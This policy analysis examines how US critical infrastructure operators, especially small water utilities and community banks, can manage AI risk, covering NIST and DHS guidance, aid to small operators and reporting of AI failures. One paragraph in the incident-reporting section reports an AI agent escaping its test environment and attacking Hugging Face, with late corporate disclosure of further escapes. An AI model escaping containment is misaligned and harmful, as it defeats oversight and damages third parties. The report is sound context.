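Workshop participants wanted guidance that suited their sectors and helped them set priorities. On 14 November 2024, a month after CSET's report appeared, DHS and its AI Safety and Security Board published a voluntary framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure. According to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the framework identifies roles for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and civil society, among others. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it targeted and practical. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing threat information, reported in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) that DHS meant to keep revising the framework.

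A framework of this kind can help a utility work out what to expect from its AI supplier, but not which of its executives should be responsible for the risk. It also didn't settle how organisations should divide their duties. Two years later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

NIST came closer to what participants had asked for in December 2025, with Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. A profile adapts a general framework to a particular use and helps readers decide what to do first. This one applies the CSF to AI in three areas:

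- **Secure** covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* mentions AI that balances loads on a power grid as an example.
- **Defend** covers using AI for cyber defence, such as detecting intruders.
- **Thwart** covers resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails.

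Because the profile covers all six CSF functions, it includes the AI-specific advice on protection that the AI RMF lacks. But its scope is cybersecurity, so the bank would need other guidance for unintentional bias. The draft is meant to simplify users' work, but its tables fill more than 70 pages, and a small utility may need help using it.

In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley published a plan for an AI RMF profile specifically for critical infrastructure. The profile would cover IT and OT, account for old equipment and limited resources, help operators explain their requirements to developers, and reconcile definitions that differ between fields. This is very close to the tailored guidance CSET requested, but so far the plan is a two-page concept note.

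Two of the workshop participants whom Crichton and colleagues thank, Katerina Megas and Martin Stanley, each co-wrote one of the NIST documents. This does not show that the report led to either profile. NIST held its own public workshop and three working sessions for the Cyber AI Profile in 2025.

NIST has been slow to release fuller drafts. It planned to release the next version of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last modified on 30 September 2026, still listed only the concept note for the critical infrastructure profile.

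NIST is also revising the AI RMF. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those instructions do not address the problems operators raised at the workshop, and it is unclear how they will affect the framework's advice on bias. A draft handbook for executives, which NIST (2026) released for comment in October, may be more useful to operators because it outlines how the main NIST frameworks relate to one another.

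| Guidance | Status in early December 2026 | What an operator can use it for now |
|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 | Final | Protecting the networks and data that AI systems depend on |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Final, under revision | Examining errors, bias and effects on people |
| DHS roles framework | Published in 2024 | Dividing duties with suppliers |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Ideas for protecting AI systems, subject to change |
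| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note | Nothing yet, though operators can send NIST comments |

Binding rules from an operator's own regulator take priority over any of this guidance. After that, a small utility could reasonably start with the CSF, then use the AI RMF only for systems whose errors could hurt someone. Waiting for the finished profiles is risky because operators are already installing AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

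### Harmonising the rules

In 2024 the United States had no overarching federal law on privacy or cybersecurity, so operators had to comply with a patchwork of state requirements. Companies with customers in Europe also had to follow the EU's data protection law and prepare for its AI Act. Workshop participants feared that AI regulation in America would become just as fragmented. They wanted governments to harmonise existing rules, and some also wanted any future state and federal AI laws to be consistent.

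The federal government has not met that request. Congress has not passed a general AI law to replace the states' rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws. In September 2026 he brought technology executives together to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). The promises AI companies make under that framework do not relieve a bank of its duties under state law.

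The same month, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stayed the same. The change leaves federal guidance and the law slightly less harmonised, and an operator comparing them must now remember that the two terms refer to the same technology.

Operators in Europe have more time to comply with the EU's AI Act, but their duties have not been reduced. The Act places extra obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, as well as most credit scoring of individuals. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these obligations. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including those above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products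 covered by other EU safety laws.

Harmonisation would mainly help large companies. A bank that lends in 30 states could replace many compliance checks with one, although a single national rule might protect borrowers less than the strictest state rules do. A town waterworks answers to one state and has little reason to think about EU law. It would probably gain more from a short list of what to do first.

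## Sharing incident information and helping smaller operators

A waterworks can't do much with a short list of priorities if it lacks the money or staff to act on them. The gap between large and small operators was one of the workshop's four themes, and it exists both between sectors and within them. The water sector has fewer resources than financial services, and a regional lender has fewer than a major bank. Crichton and colleagues divide the gap into five parts and recommend at least a partial remedy for each.

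| Gap | Problem for a small operator | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cannot afford to buy or run AI | Financial and technical assistance |
| Talent | Cannot match the salaries of AI and security specialists | Funded training, retraining current staff, help from other operators' experts |
| Data | Has too little usable data to train a model | Sharing data across the sector |
| Forums | May have few places to exchange advice and warnings | Expanding existing forums and coordinating across sectors |
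| Voice | Has little influence on standards | Large operators and sector bodies asking for its views |

The report warned that AI adoption would probably stay concentrated among the best-funded organisations. A similar gap appeared among banks with Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws faster than human experts. Large banks got early access while community banks worried about protecting themselves, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The report does not list early access as a source of inequality, but a small bank that can afford a model might still get it months after its larger rivals.

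The data gap is partly a shortage of data, but a small utility cannot always fill it by borrowing a neighbour's model, because normal readings can differ between sites. Suppose two towns use the same make of pump, but normal water pressure is 6 bar in the hilly town and 3 bar in the flat one. A model trained in the hilly town would flag the flat town's normal pressure as a burst pipe, while a model trained in the flat town could miss a leak that cut the hilly town's pressure to 4 bar.

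Most sectors have a coordinating council and an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which members exchange warnings about threats. Finance has additional bodies, such as the Cyber Risk Institute. In May 2026, an industry group called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure joined these organizations. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that the group's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. But another forum may not help a utility that has nobody to send to the meetings. If small operators don't attend, the people who write the standards may assume that every operator has a security team.

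### Lending experts and vetting products

Mutual assistance means that operators help one another. The report's example of a formal scheme is the Cyber Mutual Assistance Program, run by the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. In outline, it has three stages:

1. Utilities join the programme, which connects a network of cybersecurity professionals.
2. A participating utility has a cyber emergency and needs outside help.
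3. Professionals from the network support it.

For example, a rural electric cooperative with two IT employees might find an intruder in its billing system. An analyst at a larger company who has dealt with the same kind of attack could help the cooperative decide which machines to disconnect.

Crichton and colleagues do not give the number of requests or say who pays, so their report does not show how much of the need the programme meets. The programme is also designed for emergencies, but small operators need much of their help with AI beforehand, when they are choosing a product or interpreting a trial. An AI version would have to offer advice outside emergencies too, which would take more of the experts' time.

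Each way of paying for this help has a drawback. If the utility asking for help pays, the poorest utilities will hesitate to ask. If the helper pays, its customers subsidise another company's security. Public money avoids both problems but depends on annual budgets.

Large power companies have some selfish reasons to take part. They share a grid and often suppliers with smaller utilities, so an attack on a small one may give them early warning. Major banks have a similar incentive because they exchange payments with regional lenders, even though they compete with them. The incentive is weaker in water, where neighbouring systems may not even connect. A water scheme might also have few large members with experts to spare, so mutual assistance could work worst in the sector that needs it most. Help from other sectors would be one way to address this.

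Any such scheme can also run out of experts. Suppose 40 utilities can each lend one expert, and each incident requires three. The network can handle one incident at a time. But if a flaw in a shared product lets attackers into 20 utilities at once, those utilities need 60 experts, and the other 20 can lend only 20. AI agents make such widespread attacks more likely.

Informal help is cheaper. A large company that has spent months testing a detection product could share its results with smaller operators for almost nothing. Those results may not apply to them, though, because a company with 30 security analysts can handle a false alarm rate that would overwhelm a small water utility. The large company should therefore publish its alert counts along with its assessment of the product.

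The federal government has also begun to arrange help from industry. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*, reports that Project Lifeline 250 will give free cybersecurity assistance to hospitals in South Carolina. The assistance is for security in general, which most small operators probably need help with before they consider AI.

### Sharing data and retraining staff

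Pooled data could reduce the problem of the two towns. A model trained on data from 50 waterworks could learn that normal pressure varies, although it would still need data on what is normal in each town. Operators may refuse to share data because it is commercially valuable or could expose them to liability. Crichton and colleagues suggest starting with predictive maintenance and cyber defence, where operators' incentives are more likely to align, since a waterworks doesn't benefit when a pump fails in the next town.

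Maintenance data is easier to share than security logs. The logs can reveal a network's layout, so operators would have to remove identifying details first. Someone must also convert old or unusual records into a common format. That work would burden small utilities most, but the model would work for them only if the pool included their data.

All the participants agreed that operators need AI talent before they can adopt AI effectively. The report gives part of the job to each level:

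- Federal and state governments should fund training.
- Sectors should identify the skills they need and coordinate the programmes.
- Operators should retrain their current staff.

Some employees would learn to deploy and manage AI systems. Others would need only general knowledge, such as how to spot phishing emails and what to keep out of chatbot prompts.

It was less clear what kind of specialist operators should look for. The report considers AI experts, cybersecurity experts with some AI training, and people skilled in both fields. It says AI and cybersecurity experts need at least enough cross-training to understand each other.

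Retraining is the realistic option for a utility with one IT employee, but it takes that person away from daily work, and a better-paying company may then hire them. Several utilities could share a specialist instead. The report does not propose this, but sharing one would fit well with its argument for mutual assistance.

### What the 2026 executive order offers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make cybersecurity tools easier for these operators to obtain. Where appropriate, these tools include "covered frontier models", the government's term for AI models whose hacking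 abilities exceed a classified threshold.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators that choose to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm they are real and decide which to fix first. In July the White House said it would formally bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

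Community bankers welcomed the order, which promises them the kind of access that large banks already had. But the order sets aside no money for small operators. The White House budget office is to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities, but few water utilities develop such tools. The order's one hiring measure expands a federal route for recruiting and placing cybersecurity specialists and does not mention retraining operators' staff.

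Access to a powerful model therefore closes only part of the gap. If the model finds 300 flaws in the systems of a utility with one IT employee, that employee has 300 more flaws to fix. The clearinghouse may be more useful to such a utility, because it could at least tell the employee which flaw to fix first.

### When an AI system fails without an attack

Operators have established channels for reporting cyber incidents, and these may also cover attacks that involve AI. Crichton and colleagues found no equivalent channels for AI failures that don't involve an attacker. There may also be no patch for such failures.

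In an invented example, a town's water utility uses a model to forecast the next day's demand. One Friday the model predicts that residents will use 2 million litres on Saturday, so the utility prepares to supply 2.4 million, a 20% margin. Saturday is hotter than any day in the model's training data, residents water their gardens, and demand reaches 3 million litres. By evening the storage tank is empty and homes on the hill have lost pressure.

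Nobody broke in, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The utility could retrain the model, keep a larger reserve in hot weather or have an employee check its forecasts on days above a certain temperature. Other water utilities with similar models would benefit from knowing about the failure before the next heatwave.

On Saturday evening, however, the utility does not know the cause. An intruder who altered the meter readings could have produced the same empty tank. The report asks operators to keep records of what led up to an incident, how it unfolded and what they did afterwards. For this utility, that could mean:

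| Period | Records to keep | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Weather and meter data sent to the model, the model's version, logins | Whether someone tampered with the data or an update changed the model |
| During | The forecast, pump settings, tank levels, decisions by staff | Whether the forecast, a pump or an employee caused the shortage |
| After | Each change to the system and the results of tests | Whether the changes would have prevented the shortage |

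If the records show an intrusion, the utility can report a cyber incident and warn others through WaterISAC. If they show only a heatwave, it has no obvious place to report what happened. It could tell the supplier or submit the case to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. Its regulator may ask about the loss of pressure, but a report on that might never mention the model.

The utility would also need to know which errors count as incidents. Every forecast is slightly wrong, so reporting every error would make the important ones hard to find. The utility could report only AI errors that harm someone or interrupt a service, or would have done either if an employee had not stepped in. That would include a Saturday when the tank nearly ran dry.

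A second trigger could be a model exceeding the error rate its operator had accepted. This should not be the only trigger, because a rare error can still be serious. The gas company in the earlier example could stay within its accepted error rate and still miss a leak that other companies would want to know about.

### Formal reports or voluntary databases

Participants widely agreed that sharing information about AI failures would be useful, but disagreed about how to do it. Some favoured formal channels with explicit requirements, and others preferred informal ones such as public databases.

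Reporting requirements would give a more complete picture if operators complied. They would also add paperwork for small utilities and could make staff reluctant to record mistakes that a regulator might punish. A voluntary database is easier to set up, but it cannot show how common a failure is. Ten reports about demand forecasts could mean that only ten utilities had trouble, or that hundreds did and most didn't report it.

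AI companies' recent conduct is a reason to doubt purely voluntary disclosure. After an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further escapes. These disclosures often came weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the escapes, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A waterworks has fewer technical staff than OpenAI and may be no more willing to publicise its failures.

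A mixed system seems best. Operators would have to report serious harm, while reports of near misses would stay voluntary and carry some legal protection. For example, a waterworks would have to report a tank that ran empty but could choose whether to report one that nearly did.

### Existing ISACs or a new centre

Crichton and colleagues recommend sharing AI security information through the existing ISACs. They leave open where reports about safety problems, such as wrong outputs, should go. Sending these to the ISACs too would avoid duplication and give analysts a fuller view of the risks. Separate centres could provide more specialised advice and would spare the ISACs from sorting through reports unrelated to security.

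The existing ISAC is the better choice for a small operator. The waterworks could send one report on Saturday evening, before it knew whether it had been attacked, and let the ISAC's analysts decide who should handle it. With separate centres, it would have to diagnose the failure first or report it twice.

The report's example of a separate safety centre is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a programme operated by MITRE. It is a precedent for analysing safety problems across one industry, but infrastructure operators' systems are harder to compare. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so one airline's discovery can apply directly to another. Two waterworks may configure the same pump differently, so a report from one would need to describe its setup in detail before the other could use it.

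Crichton and colleagues also want the sectors to consider a central analysis centre for safety and security. It would track where operators use AI, develop best practices and look for patterns across sectors. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a power company all use chatbots built on the same language model, and an update makes all three give customers wrong answers. Each sector's ISAC might receive one odd report, but the centre would receive all three and could suspect the update. One possible host was a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had recommended.

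### The channels in December 2026

In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of an ISAC for AI security. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen said that government and industry were still in talks and that he did not know when the talks would finish, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

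The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind much existing information sharing, is due to expire on 11 December 2026 under a law approved in September, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains. The Act allows companies to exchange signs of cyber threats, and ways to counter them, with one another and the government. It also protects them from liability for certain kinds of sharing and network monitoring. If it lapses, companies may hesitate to monitor their networks or pass on warnings, because some defensive monitoring could then break wiretapping rules.

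Renewing the Act would not help the waterworks much. Its protection covers information about cyber threats and defences, so it probably would not cover a report of a forecast that failed in a heatwave. The clearinghouse looks for software flaws, and the planned ISAC would focus on AI security, so neither is an obvious place to report the failure.

The White House's AI task force could change some of this, since one of its subcommittees works with infrastructure operators and another deals with incident reporting. President Trump announced the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

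On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage operators to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, The Express Tribune reported. They also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. Those standards might eventually cover failures like the waterworks' forecast, but only if the developer hears about them. The meeting produced no rules or new legal protections.

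CISA has been missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that the task force could struggle to work with operators without CISA. The agency may still have a role in private, and Executive Order 14409 gave it several jobs. Its late-November alert on AI agents shows that it still responds to attacks and advises operators.

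CISA is doing this with far fewer people. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and proposed reducing its budget by a further $700 million. More than a thousand employees have left, including experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with.

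The administration, by contrast, says the order aims to strengthen security by working with companies while avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort across the government. Andersen, who has served as CISA's acting director, insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the June order. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that in October CISA set out a yearlong review of its capabilities as it rebuilds. But Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, notes that the plan mentions AI only briefly.

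Local governments, which run many waterworks, have had to take on more of their own cyber defence since federal support for the Multi-State ISAC changed. Many of these governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. In September the non-profit Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). State and local governments and infrastructure organisations, including the Multi-State ISAC, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first.

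The pilot is close to what Crichton and colleagues had in mind for small operators, since it offers AI for cyber defence through an existing network. It should measure how many weaknesses the participants fix, because finding more will not help a town that has nobody to fix them. Participants should also ask who can see the lists of weaknesses and who will pay when the pilot ends.
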